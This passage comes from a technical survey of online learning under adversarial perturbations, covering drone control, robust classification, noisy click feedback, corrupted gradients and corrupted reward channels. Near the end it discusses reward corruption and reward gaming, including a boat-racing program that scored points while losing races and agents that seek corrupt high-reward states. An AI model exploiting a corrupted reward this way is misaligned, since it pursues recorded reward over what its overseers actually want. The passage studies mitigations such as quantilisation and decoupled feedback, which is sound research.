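where w_t is the disturbance, in this case the wind. In general s_t, x_t and w_t are lists of numbers, and A and B are matrices that the learner knows. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, let an adversary choose w_t in every round, up to some maximum size, along with a cost c_t(s_t, x_t). The cost must be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that following its slope downhill leads to the minimum. The learner acts before it sees that round's cost or disturbance. Afterwards it sees the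 new state and can work out w_t by subtraction.

The comparators are linear controllers, which push back in proportion to the state: x_t = −K s_t. Agarwal and colleagues admit every K that is "strongly stable", a condition which ensures that r rounds after a disturbance, at most κ²(1 − δ)^r of its effect remains, for fixed constants κ and δ. The regret is

R̃ = Σ c_t(s_t, x_t) − min_K Σ c_t(s_t^K, x_t^K),

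where s_t^K and x_t^K are the states and actions that controller K would have produced if it had flown the drone from the first round in the same wind. The comparator needs a flight of its own because actions have lasting effects. A bad push in round 3 leaves the drone in the wrong place in round 4, and it would be unfair to hand that position to a comparator that would never have pushed that way.

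*Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2025) splits the state s_t into s̄_t, which the learner's actions alone would have produced, and d_t, which the wind alone would have produced, so that s_t = s̄_t + d_t. This lets us write the problem in the notation of true loss plus attack. If the cost f_t depends only on the state, the true loss is f_t(s̄_t) and the perturbed loss is f_t(s̄_t + d_t). The attack function is the perturbed loss minus the true loss, and it is negative whenever the wind blows the drone towards the marker.

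A small example shows why the true loss is a poor guide here. In it, A = B = 1, the cost is s_t², and the drone starts on the marker. The table gives the cost per round of three controllers once the drone's motion settles into a pattern.

| Controller | Still air | Steady gust (w_t = 1 in every round) | Alternating gust (w_t = 1, −1, 1, …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.5 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.44 |
| K = 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
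| K = 1.5 | 0 | 0.44 | 4.00 |

In still air every controller stays on the marker, so the true loss doesn't distinguish between them. Only the perturbed losses show how strongly the drone should correct for wind. It should correct hard in a steady gust and gently in an alternating one, where the next gust will push it partway back.

H∞ control, an older approach from control theory, plans for the worst possible disturbances. Of the three controllers, K = 1 has the best worst case, because gusts of size 1 can push it at most 1 from the marker but can push either of the others to 2. Its loss is 1 per round in both winds, while a learner with sublinear regret eventually averages 0.44 or less in each. Agarwal and colleagues call the worst-case approach overly pessimistic for this reason. In *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control*, Foster and Simchowitz (2020) place regret between H∞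 control and the other main tradition, which assumes random noise. Their comparator class contains the best controller of each tradition, so a learner with low regret does nearly as well as both on the disturbances that actually occurred.

### Learning from past disturbances

The obvious method would be to adjust K a little after every round in whichever direction lowers the cost. Unfortunately, the cost need not be convex in K. In the drone example, controller K produces the state

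s_{t+1} = w_t + (1 − K) w_{t−1} + (1 − K)² w_{t−2} + …,

which contains ever higher powers of K. Agarwal and colleagues get around this with a different kind of policy, which reacts to past disturbances directly:

x_t = −K₀ s_t + M₁ w_{t−1} + M₂ w_{t−2} + … + M_H w_{t−H}.

K₀ is a fixed controller that keeps the system stable, and the learner adjusts only the coefficients M₁ to M_H. With K₀ = 1, the drone's next state is w_t + M₁ w_{t−1} + … + M_H w_{t−H}. This state is linear in the coefficients, so the cost is convex in them and gradient descent works.

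These policies can imitate any of the linear controllers, so little is lost by the change. Setting M_i = (−0.5)^i reproduces K = 1.5, and M_i = 0.5^i reproduces K = 0.5. The coefficients shrink quickly, so if the learner keeps only the first ten, the omitted terms add up to less than 0.001. In general, the learner has to remember on the order of (log T)/δ disturbances.

The current state depends on the coefficients the learner used in earlier rounds as well as the ones it uses now. When the algorithm takes a gradient step, it ignores this and calculates the cost as if the current coefficients had been in use for the last H rounds and the state before that had been zero. The steps are small, so the coefficients change slowly and this approximation introduces little error. The resulting regret is of order √T log T, with a constant that depends on the steepness of the costs, the maximum size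 of the disturbances and δ. Earlier √T bounds required random disturbances with mean zero, and the efficient algorithms also required quadratic costs.

The new policies can beat every linear controller. In a steady gust, M₁ = −1 gives s_{t+1} = w_t − w_{t−1} = 0, so the drone stays on the marker. In an alternating gust, M₁ = 1 keeps it there. Hebbar and Langbort point out that the algorithm's regret against the best of the new policies is also of order √T.

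### Faster rates and wider comparison classes

Foster and Simchowitz reduced the regret to order log³ T when the cost is a fixed quadratic that the learner knows. Their algorithm compares each action with the one an optimal controller would take if it knew all future disturbances. With quadratic costs, that controller's action is a fixed multiple of the state plus a correction that depends only on the disturbances. The learner can copy the first part exactly and has to learn only the second, so it no longer matters that the learner and its comparators are in different states. The learner can evaluate the correction after a short delay, once it has seen some later disturbances.

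This is a large improvement in theory, but if the constants are equal, which they need not be, log³ T is larger than √T until T reaches about 24 million. The result also depends on knowing A and B. Foster and Simchowitz cite proofs that logarithmic regret is impossible when both matrices are unknown, even if the disturbances are Gaussian noise.

*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) drops the requirement that the comparators be linear and allows any N policies, including neural networks. Since the learner knows A and B and can recover past disturbances, it can simulate where the drone would be now if each policy had flown it from the start. Hedge weights the N simulated flights, and the learner steers the real drone towards their weighted average. When the weights change, the average jumps at once and the drone has to catch up, but Hedge's weights change slowly enough to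 limit the loss this adds. The regret is of order √(T log N), the same as Hedge's in a problem with no physical system. This bound requires that the simulated flights stay within a bounded distance of each other and that closing the gaps between them adds a bounded amount of loss.

If the costs are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola, the regret falls to order log N and stops growing with T. Xu also improves the bounds against linear controllers when disturbances fade slowly. On a common scale, ignoring logarithms, Agarwal and colleagues' bound multiplies √T by δ^(−11/2), while Xu's multiplies it by δ^(−5/2) if the controller that closes the gaps has the same δ. For δ = 0.1, the factors are about 316,000 and 316. A guarantee with the larger factor is not much use to an engineer, though the older algorithm may do much better than its upper bound.

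### Classifying altered inputs

A spam filter has to classify the message that arrives, whatever the spammer might have written if there had been no filter. Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, turns this kind of problem into a game with two labels, 0 and 1. In round t the adversary shows the learner an altered input u′_t, and the learner predicts a label ŷ_t. The adversary then reveals the original input u_t and its correct label y_t. It knows how the learner will predict and may choose the original accordingly, as long as u′_t belongs to S(u_t), the set of permitted versions of u_t. The regret is

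Σ 1[ŷ_t ≠ y_t] − min_h Σ max over u′ in S(u_t) of 1[h(u′) ≠ y_t],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Regret here compares the learner's loss on the perturbed inputs u′_t with each comparator h's robust loss. The robust loss of h is never smaller than its loss on u′_t, so this regret is never larger than R̃. With N classifiers to choose from, Hedge's bound on R̃ also bounds this regret, so no new theory is needed. An infinite class of classifiers is harder because log N is then infinite.

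In 1988, Nick Littlestone found the right measure of difficulty for unaltered inputs. It is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every learner while some classifier in the class is always correct. Ashkezari extends this Littlestone dimension to altered inputs. The adversary's plan is a tree, and each node holds two originals, u⁰ and u¹, whose sets of permitted versions overlap. The adversary shows an input from the overlap, which could have come from either original. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary reveals u⁰ with label 0, and if the learner predicts 0, the adversary reveals u¹ with label 1. Each prediction leads to a different next node. The plan works if, for every path through the tree, some classifier in the class gives the right label to each revealed original and all its permitted versions. The adversarial Littlestone dimension, L, is the depth of the deepest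 tree that works.

An adversary with such a tree can force L mistakes. Ashkezari proves that it cannot force more if some classifier in the class has zero robust loss over the whole game. The proof begins with an easier "orientation game", in which the adversary shows both u⁰ and u¹ and the learner must say which is real. The learner keeps a list of the classifiers that have been right so far on all permitted versions of the originals. For each possible answer, it computes the dimension of the list that would remain if that answer were correct, and it predicts the answer with the larger dimension.

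Suppose the prediction is wrong but the dimension has not fallen. Then both possible lists have dimension L, so each has a tree of depth L. Placing the two trees under the pair (u⁰, u¹) gives a tree of depth L + 1 for the list before the split, which is impossible because that list has dimension L. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, so the learner can make at most L mistakes.

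In the real game the learner sees only u′_t, which may have come from many originals, so it holds a tournament. It matches every candidate with label 0 against every candidate with label 1, and the orientation learner picks the winner of each match. If one candidate beats all its opponents, the learner predicts that candidate's label. When the prediction is wrong, the real original must have lost a match, so the orientation learner also made a mistake. The orientation learner makes at most L mistakes, so the learner in the real game also makes at most L.

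If every classifier has some robust loss, the best achievable regret lies between order √(TL) and order √(TL log T). The upper bound comes from running Hedge with one expert for every set of at most L rounds. Each expert is a copy of the learner just described that updates only in its own set of rounds. There are about T^L experts, so with T = 10,000 and L = 9 the algorithm would need about 10³⁶ of them, which is far too many to run.

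Ashkezari also considers a learner that does not know S and has only a list of G possibilities. When some classifier has zero robust loss under the true S, the learner can limit its mistakes to (L + 1) log₂ G, or about 100 for L = 9 and a thousand possibilities. The assumption that the learner sees the original input after each round is harder to justify. A spam filter, for example, never receives the message the spammer would have written if there were no filter. Ashkezari leaves open whether learning is still possible without the originals.

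### Thresholds on a line

L can be infinite even for very simple classifiers. Suppose the inputs are real numbers and each classifier has a threshold θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for inputs at or above θ and 0 for inputs below. The adversary may move an input by at most γ.

Suppose the thresholds between a and b are consistent with everything revealed so far, and let mid be the midpoint of that interval. The adversary shows the learner mid, which could have come from mid − γ or from mid + γ. If the learner answers 1, the adversary reveals mid − γ with label 0. Every input from mid − 2γ to mid must then have label 0, which leaves the thresholds between mid and b. If the learner answers 0, the adversary reveals mid + γ with label 1, which leaves the thresholds between a and mid. Either way the learner has made a mistake and half of the interval remains, so the adversary can repeat this forever,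 whatever the value of γ.

With γ = 0.1, the learner might first see 0.5. It answers 1, and the original turns out to be 0.4 with label 0. It next sees 0.75 and answers 0, and the original turns out to be 0.85 with label 1. After 20 such rounds the learner has made 20 mistakes, while every threshold in some interval about a millionth wide has made none. Randomising helps only to a limited extent, because an adversary that chooses between the two originals by tossing a coin makes any learner wrong in half the rounds on average. If there were only 1,000 possible thresholds, the halving would stop after 9 mistakes.

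Oddly, the original inputs in this example are easy to classify, since every input with label 0 lies more than 2γ below every input with label 1. The learner fails only because the adversary moves every input into the gap.

### Ordinary errors against robust comparators

Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, study a learner that sees the originals. They define regret as the learner's number of ordinary errors minus the robust loss of the best comparator, which counts an error whenever the comparator mislabels any point within γ of u_t. If S(u_t) is this set of points, the formula is the same as Ashkezari's. The only difference is that Ashkezari's learner sees u′_t instead of u_t when it predicts.

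That difference is enough to make thresholds learnable. The algorithm chooses a grid so that every input is within γ of a grid point, and replaces each input with such a point before classifying it. For γ = 0.1 and inputs between 0 and 1, the grid can consist of the five points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Thresholds can label five points in only six different ways, so the learner can run Hedge with six experts. If a comparator correctly classifies every point within γ of the input, it also correctly classifies the grid point, so the corresponding expert errs only when the comparator has a robust loss of 1.

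Hedge's bound for six experts and 10,000 rounds is about 95. Reducing γ to 0.001 requires 500 grid points and 501 experts, which raises the bound only to 176. In general, the bound is of order √(T v log(en/v)), where n is the number of grid points and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have v = 1. Montasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

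This mixed regret gives a useful guarantee where ordinary regret gives none. If the comparators did not have to withstand perturbation, the adversary could place the original inputs at the successive midpoints, and no learner would have sublinear regret against thresholds even without an attack. Requiring comparators to withstand perturbation rules out those that succeed only by a very small margin. But the guarantee covers only errors on unaltered inputs. Someone whose inputs arrive altered can't use it as a substitute for low perturbed loss, and the threshold game shows that no general bound of this kind could hold for altered inputs.

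### When the comparator does badly too

Low regret is worth little if the comparator performs badly. Hebbar and Langbort raise this objection against linear controllers, and their example needs no disturbance. Suppose the drone ought to hover 3 metres to the right of the marker, so that its loss is (s_t − 3)². Every stabilising linear controller brings it to the marker, where its loss is 9 per round. A learner that keeps the drone there has a regret close to zero but still incurs a loss of 9 in every round.

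Perturbations can weaken the comparators in the same way. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and γ is so large that the adversary can turn any input into any other. Only classifiers that always give the same answer can then have zero robust loss in any round, and L falls from infinity to 1. If half the correct labels are 0 and half are 1, even the best classifier has a robust loss of T/2, so a learner that tosses a coin in every round has an expected regret of zero. A similar problem arises in less extreme cases. A learner that only matched the robust loss of RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 classifier would still make mistakes about a quarter of the time.

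The usual reply is to keep the perturbed loss and choose a better comparator. Hebbar and Langbort propose the best fixed action, meaning the same push in every round, applied after a stabilising controller has dealt with any instability. Their algorithm keeps a target state, moves it slightly down the gradient of the cost after each round, and applies the push that would hold the system at the target if there were no disturbances. Its regret is of order √T against the best constant push under the same disturbances. In 20 simulations of 1,000 rounds each, the best constant push consistently had a lower cost than the best policy of the kind Agarwal and colleagues use.

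Those simulations drew the costs and disturbances independently in each round, which suits a constant push because past disturbances carry no information about the next one. In the drone example, which controller does better depends on the wind. With K₀ = 1 as the stabilising controller, a constant push of −1 cancels the steady gust completely and has a cost of 0, compared with 0.44 for the best linear controller in the table. In the alternating gust, no constant push has a cost below 1, while the linear controller K = 0.5 still has a cost of 0.44. Affine controllers, which have the form x_t = −K s_t + b, include both kinds, so they can do well in either wind. Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control*, have since obtained regret of order √T against the steady states that affine controllers can reach. Their algorithm has to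 solve non-convex problems, but approximate solutions are good enough.

Regret guarantees weaken when the comparator is strong enough. Jiang (2023), in *Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization*, studies a firm that sets a budget in each period and then allocates resources within it, while an adversary corrupts some of the parameters. Jiang scores both the firm and its comparator after corruption, but the comparator knows the distribution behind each period's parameters and may change its decisions over time. Against this comparator, any algorithm's worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of corruptions. Jiang's algorithm achieves that rate plus a term of order √T. Hedge avoids the corruption term because it only has to match a fixed action.

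## The case for minimising the true loss

An error in a shop's click log changes only the log, whereas wind moves the drone itself. If a network fault loses the record of a click, the customer has still clicked and may still buy something. The shop's income depends on the true loss rather than the perturbed loss the shop records, so by Ito's test regret should be defined using the true loss.

Minimising the perturbed loss can even help an attacker. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe a bot that repeatedly makes searches that trigger an ad but never clicks on it. The ad then looks unpopular, so a learner with low perturbed regret replaces it with a competitor's ad, as the fraudster intended. Lykouris and colleagues nevertheless define regret by the corrupted reward, unlike Gupta and colleagues and *Online Learning to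 Rank under Corruption*.

The learner never sees the true loss l_t, so any guarantee about the true regret R needs an assumption about how the perturbed loss relates to the true one. The case for minimising the true loss depends on how well that assumption holds.

### Clicks misrecorded at random

Resler and Mansour (2018), in *Adversarial Online Learning with noise*, begin with the mild assumption that an adversary chooses the true losses, each 0 or 1, but the errors in the feedback are random. A website might miss a click because of a logging error, record it wrongly because of a browser's privacy settings, or attribute it to the wrong person because several people share a computer. Each observed loss c_t(x) is wrong with the same probability p for every action x and round t. In this report's notation, c_t is the perturbed loss l̃_t.

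Resler and Mansour write the error rate as

p = (1 − ε)/2,

so that ε = 1 − 2p measures how informative the feedback is. (This ε is unrelated to the limit on changes to an image.) If ε = 1, every record is correct. If ε = 0, the records are coin tosses.

Suppose first that the learner has full information and knows p. It can then replace each observation with the estimate

(c_t(x) − p) / (1 − 2p),

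which equals the true loss on average. For example, if p = 0.4, then ε = 0.2, and the learner counts an observed 1 as a loss of 3 and an observed 0 as a loss of −2. When the true loss is 1, it observes a 1 with probability 0.6, so the estimate averages 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1. When the true loss is 0, the average is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. Each estimate is far from the truth, but the errors tend to cancel over many rounds.

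The learner runs Hedge on these estimates. The analysis bounds its expected true regret by log N/η plus η times the sum, over all rounds, of the average squared estimate. The average square is at most 1/ε², so

R ≤ log N/η + ηT/ε².

A learning rate of η = ε√(log N / T) makes the two terms equal and gives

R ≤ (2/ε)√(T log N).

With N = 10 actions, T = 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.2, each term is about 759 and the bound is about 1,517. Without noise, the same formula gives 303. The noise multiplies the bound by 1/ε = 5, so the learner needs 1/ε² = 25 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret, which means 10,000 noisy rounds give the same guarantee as about 400 noiseless ones.

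No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Resler and Mansour let the adversary secretly pick one action to have loss 1 with probability 1/2 − δ, while every other action has loss 1 with probability 1/2. After the noise, the best action's observed loss is 1 with probability 1/2 − εδ, so its observed advantage is ε times its true advantage. The adversary sets δ just small enough that, even after T rounds, some other action often looks better by chance. The proof as written assumes at least e¹⁸ actions, or about 66 million, so it does not cover the example with ten.

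### Why the raw feedback is enough

A website may not know how often its records are wrong. Fortunately, a learner facing a constant error rate doesn't need to know it. If the true loss is 0, the learner observes a 1 with probability p. If the true loss is 1, it observes a 1 with probability 1 − p, which equals p + ε. Both cases fit the formula

E[c_t(x)] = p + ε l_t(x),

where E stands for the average over the noise. The constant p adds the same amount to every action's expected loss, so it cancels when we compare the learner with the best action x*:

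E[Σ c_t(x_t) − Σ c_t(x*)] = ε E[Σ l_t(x_t) − Σ l_t(x*)].

Expected perturbed regret against x* is therefore ε times expected true regret, so dividing a bound on expected perturbed regret by ε gives a bound on expected true regret. For ten actions, 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.2, the Hedge bound √(T log N / 2) is about 107, which limits expected true regret to about 537. This is about a third of Resler and Mansour's figure, because their analysis uses a looser version of Hedge's bound.

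In fact, Hedge makes the same choices with raw feedback as with the estimates, provided the learning rates correspond. Subtracting p from every action's loss does not affect its probabilities, and dividing the losses by ε has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by ε. Using the estimates with η = ε√(log N / T) is thus equivalent to using the raw feedback with η = √(log N / T), or about 0.015 in the example. The second rate does not depend on ε. (The theorem about raw feedback states a rate that includes ε, but its proof uses the one that does not.)

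The argument also holds under bandit feedback. The learner divides each observed loss by its probability of choosing that action, as EXP3 does, and its regret is at most (2/ε)√(TN log N), which is about 4,800 in the example.

These guarantees hold even though the corruption budget C is very large. With ten actions and an error rate of 40%, at least one of the ten records is wrong in 99.4% of rounds, so C is about 9,940 out of a possible 10,000. The bound |R − R̃| ≤ 2C is then useless, but the learner still succeeds because the errors are as likely to affect good actions as bad ones.

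An adversary that could choose which records to falsify would do much more harm at the same error rate. Suppose action A always has a loss of 0, and action B has a loss of 1 in 40% of rounds and 0 in the rest. If the adversary records A's loss as 1 in those same rounds, the two actions look identical. The learner can only guess between them, and its expected regret is 0.2T, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds.

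Balcan and colleagues describe this line of work as minimising true loss "in the presence of adversarial noise", which is a little unfortunate because the noise in Resler and Mansour's model is random and the adversary chooses only the losses. Applying Resler and Mansour's bound to a click farm would badly underestimate the harm it could do.

### When the error rate varies

The scaling argument holds only if every action has the same error rate. Suppose A has a loss of 1 in 10% of rounds but 40% of its records are wrong, while B has a loss of 1 in 30% of rounds and all its records are correct. The learner observes a loss for A in 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42% of rounds and for B in 30%. Hedge run on the raw feedback will choose B more and more often, and its true regret will grow by about 0.2 per round. A learner that knows both error rates can avoid this regret growth by using the estimates instead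 of the raw feedback.

Resler and Mansour also study error rates that change from round to round. In their main example, each action gets a new ε every round, drawn uniformly from [0, 1], so p lies between 0 and 1/2 and averages 1/4. The table gives the order of the best achievable regret, omitting logarithmic factors for bandit feedback.

| Feedback | Constant ε, known or unknown | Varying ε, seen by the learner | Varying ε, unseen |
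|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | (1/ε)√(T log N) | T^(2/3) (log N)^(1/3) | T |
| Bandit | (1/ε)√(TN) | T^(2/3) N^(1/3) | T |

A learner that sees the values of ε before it acts can use the estimates again, but they become very large when ε is close to 0. With ε = 0.01, an observed 1 counts as a loss of 50.5 and an observed 0 as −49.5. Resler and Mansour therefore ignore any observation with ε below (log N / T)^(1/3). For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this threshold is about 0.061, so the learner discards the noisiest 6% of its data. The resulting bound is 3T^(2/3)(log N)^(1/3), or about 1,840 in this example.

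An adversary that sees the noise levels can make this rate unavoidable by giving all actions the same loss in rounds with fairly clean feedback and making one action better only in the noisiest rounds. The learner then has to find the best action using only the least informative feedback.

The rate improves if very noisy observations are rarer. If the probability that ε is below θ is at most θ^α for every θ, the regret is at most of order T^((2+α)/(2+2α)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent approaches 1/2, its value without noise, as α grows, and approaches 1 as α shrinks to 0.

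If the learner cannot see the noise levels but the adversary can, the adversary can make a bad action look exactly as good as a better one. The proof uses two actions:

| | Better action | Worse action |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a true loss of 1 | A random 25% | The 50% in which p is at least 1/4 |
| Average error rate when the true loss is 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Average error rate when the true loss is 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
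| Rounds with an observed loss of 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The adversary places the worse action's losses in the rounds where the records are least reliable. Many of those losses are then recorded as zeros, while few of the action's real zeros are recorded as losses. The observations for the two actions have the same distribution, so more data cannot help the learner tell them apart. The learner picks the worse action half the time on average, and each such pick adds an expected loss of 1/4, so its regret is T/8.

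For 10,000 rounds, this is 1,250, about the same as the upper bound of 1,232 for a learner that sees the noise levels. For a million rounds, it is 125,000, while that upper bound is only about 26,600.

Hedge on the raw feedback has linear regret here because the adversary can match losses to noise levels, which makes otherwise random errors almost as harmful as chosen ones. If the adversary had to choose the losses before the noise levels were known, the average observation would be 1/4 + l_t(x)/2 for every action. By the scaling argument, Hedge's regret would then be at most twice its usual bound, even with varying noise.

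### Corrupted gradients

The errors that fraudsters and faulty sensors introduce usually aren't random, so another approach is to allow arbitrary errors but limit the total corruption. Amir and colleagues do this for experts' losses, and Zhang and Cutkosky do it for gradients.

In this problem, an action is a point x_t, such as the parameters of a statistical model, and the true loss is convex. The learner should receive g_t, the gradient of the true loss at x_t, but it receives g̃_t, which may be wrong. Let G be an upper limit on the length of the true gradients. The amount of corruption, k, can be either the number of corrupted rounds, which suits large errors in a few rounds, or the total size of the errors divided by G, which suits small errors spread over many rounds.

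Convexity gives a simple relation between gradients and regret:

l_t(x_t) − l_t(x*) ≤ g_t · (x_t − x*).

If the learner uses g̃_t in place of g_t, the right-hand side changes by at most the size of the error times the distance between x_t and x*, which is at most D in a region of diameter D. Even an algorithm that ignores the corruption therefore has at most about kGD of extra regret if no single error is larger than G. Zhang and Cutkosky credit van Erven and colleagues with a bound of order DG(√T + k) that also allows larger errors.

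Many problems have no natural boundary. Logistic regression, for example, usually puts no limit on its coefficients. Algorithms for unbounded problems let x_t grow exponentially while the gradients keep pointing the same way, so that they can reach a distant comparator quickly. This makes them vulnerable to false gradients. If each false gradient made the action 10% larger, 20 would make it 6.7 times as large, and 100 would make it almost 14,000 times as large. The damage from the next error would then be proportional to the new distance.

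Zhang and Cutkosky demonstrate the problem by running KT-bettor, a standard algorithm, on the loss |x − 1|, which is minimised at 1. In a run of T = 400 rounds, they reversed k = 20 gradients, starting at round 300. The algorithm's action moved away from 1 exponentially fast, which caused large regret. The damage relative to a clean run grew as they raised k to as much as 70, with T = k² each time.

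Their own algorithm first clips the gradients, shortening any longer than G to length G without changing its direction. Clipping never moves a received gradient further from the true one. The remaining errors can still add a loss of about kG times the greatest distance the learner reaches from its starting point, so the algorithm also penalises distance.

The penalty is hard to design because it affects the comparator too. A constant penalty strong enough to stop a brief excursion would charge a distant comparator in all T rounds. Zhang and Cutkosky instead scale the penalty down as the learner's past distances accumulate. Over the whole game, the learner's penalties offset the damage from corruption, while those of the comparator add up to only about kG|x*|, where |x*| is its distance from the start. The regret is then of order

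|x*| G (√T + k),

ignoring logarithms. Zhang and Cutkosky prove a matching lower bound for a comparator at any chosen distance.

When T = 10,000, √T is 100, so 100 corrupted rounds only double the expression in brackets, and 1,000 corrupted rounds make it 11 times as large. If the comparator is the starting point, the regret stays below a constant no matter how large k is. A learner that starts from a sensible default therefore never does much worse than the default. The main practical drawback is that the algorithm needs an upper bound on k in advance.

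The algorithm also requires the value of G. Without corruption, a learner could estimate G from the length of the longest gradient so far, but one enormous false gradient would ruin that estimate. Zhang and Cutkosky raise the clipping threshold only after k + 1 gradients have exceeded it, since false gradients alone cannot account for so many. They also add a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, because it eventually outweighs kG times the distance whatever G is. Not knowing G adds a term of order (|x*|² + G²)k to the regret. They leave open whether the regret must depend this much on k.

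Small errors can be much cheaper if the losses are strongly convex. van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2022), in *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning*, study a learner that combines the numerical predictions of N experts. An adversary adds an error b_t to the slope of the loss in round t. The true regret is at most a term of order (log N)/μ, which does not grow with T, plus

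Σ b_t² / μ,

where μ measures how sharply the losses curve. For squared error, μ = 2. Errors of 0.01 in all 10,000 rounds then add only 0.5 to the bound, while errors of 1 in 100 rounds add 50, although the errors sum to 100 in both cases.

An error in the slope adds to the regret at most its size times the distance between the learner's prediction and the best expert's. When that distance is small, the error has little effect. When it is large, the curvature of the loss offsets most of the error's effect, because it makes the true regret lower than an estimate from the slope alone, by an amount that grows with the square of the distance.

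### When nothing links the observed reward to the true one

Suppose a household robot learns from a reward sensor that short-circuits in the shower and then always shows the maximum reward. Averaging more readings from the shower won't help, because they are all false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, use this example to study what a learner can do when its feedback is systematically wrong. They also cite a boat-racing program that collected points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

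In their model, an agent moves between states, each of which has a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent observes a reward that may differ from the true one in a way that depends on the state. Its regret is the true reward it would have collected with the best policy for its environment, minus the true reward it collected.

Their first theorem is that when an agent has no information about which true rewards or corruptions are possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. This is because every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption makes the agent observe the same rewards. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per round.

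With two states, for example, the shower might truly be worth 1 and the kitchen 0, or the reverse. A robot that spends a fraction f of its time in the shower has regret (1 − f)T in the first case and fT in the second. Always choosing the wrong room gives regret T. The larger of the two regrets is at least T/2 for any f, and no algorithm can guarantee less because the observations contain no information about which case is real.

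The next step is to assume that corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues considered requiring the observed reward to be within a small distance of the true one, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. A corruption budget C would not help either, since one permanently broken sensor can add corruption in every round and make C grow in proportion to T. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that some states are safe, meaning their observed rewards are always correct, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt.

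This is still not enough, even if the agent can reach any state, stay there for any length of time, and find high rewards in many places. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of such environments, each with at most two corrupt states, where two natural kinds of agent fail almost completely. With 100 risky states, their worst-case regret approaches 0.99 per round.

The first kind of agent maximises observed reward, so it goes to the corrupt state where observed reward is highest. The second kind treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects given its beliefs. But after it has visited every state, it will almost always expect more true reward from one state than from any other, and in some environment consistent with its observations that state is corrupt and nearly worthless. The agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so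 observations from other states can't correct the mistake.

Learning becomes possible with decoupled feedback, where the agent can check a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards when it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer because at most q of the reports can be false, so three reports are enough when one state is corrupt. An agent that then maximises expected true reward has sublinear true regret.

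This condition is realistic for some sources of feedback. Human evaluators can assess a situation after the agent has returned to a laboratory with reliable sensors, and an agent can learn from stories the value of a state it is not in. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because the supervisor's choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states, and the agent may misperceive them. An online shop could similarly check clicks against payments, if whoever fakes the clicks cannot also fake the payments.

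The proof guarantees that learning takes a finite time, but its upper limit on the expected time can be very large. With 100 states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states, the limit is about 21 trillion steps. The proof uses an agent that explores at random, and an agent that planned its exploration should learn much faster.

If no such checks are available, randomisation can still reduce the damage. A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. It gives up the chance to pursue the highest observed reward, but it will probably avoid the corrupt states if they are only a small part of the list. Under the same assumptions about the environment, and with the best threshold, its average regret is at most

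1 − (1 − √(q/n))²,

where n is the number of states. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06 per round, and if 1% are, it is 0.19. Both are much better than 0.99, but neither bound shrinks as the agent gains experience, so the guarantee still allows true regret to grow in proportion to T.

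## The case for keeping both regrets small

Ito's test for choosing between the two regrets depends on what the adversary corrupts, which is often unclear. If a shop's log shows unusually few sales at a certain price, customers may have stayed away, or some purchases may be missing from the log. The shop should judge itself on the perturbed loss in the first case and on the true loss in the second. If its learner has low regret on both, the shop doesn't need to know which happened.

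The relevant loss can also change over time. Suppose a fault on the payment page deters some customers for a month. The shop incurs the perturbed loss until it repairs the page, but the prices it has learned by then should also suit customers after the repair.

Balcan and colleagues aim for low regret on both losses, although their learner observes only the perturbed one. They give little reason for this goal beyond remarking that people are typically interested in both. They show that one standard algorithm achieves low regret on both, provided that neither the jumps in the perturbed losses nor the attacks are concentrated in any small region.

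### Losses with jumps

Their formal model is more abstract than the altered images they use to introduce it. The learner chooses a point x_t from a region of d-dimensional space, and the adversary changes the losses of some points. They think of the region as a space of inputs, but the theorems also apply if the points are prices or a classifier's parameters.

Pricing is a simple example because d = 1. In each round a shop sets a price x between 0 and 1, and a visitor then bids the most they would pay. If the bid is at least x, the visitor buys at price x and the shop's loss is 1 − x. Otherwise the loss is 1. As the price rises, the loss falls steadily until the price reaches the bid, and above the bid it jumps to 1. The shop has full information because it can work out from the bid what it would have lost at every other price.

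A loss is L-Lipschitz if moving from one action to another changes it by at most L times the distance between them. (This L is a slope and is unrelated to the Littlestone dimension.) A piecewise L-Lipschitz loss is L-Lipschitz within each of several pieces but may jump at the boundaries between them. The shop's losses are piecewise 1-Lipschitz with one jump each. Such losses are also common when a learner tunes an algorithm's parameters, because a slightly different parameter can lead to a series of different decisions (Balcan, Dick and Vitercik, 2017, *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization*).

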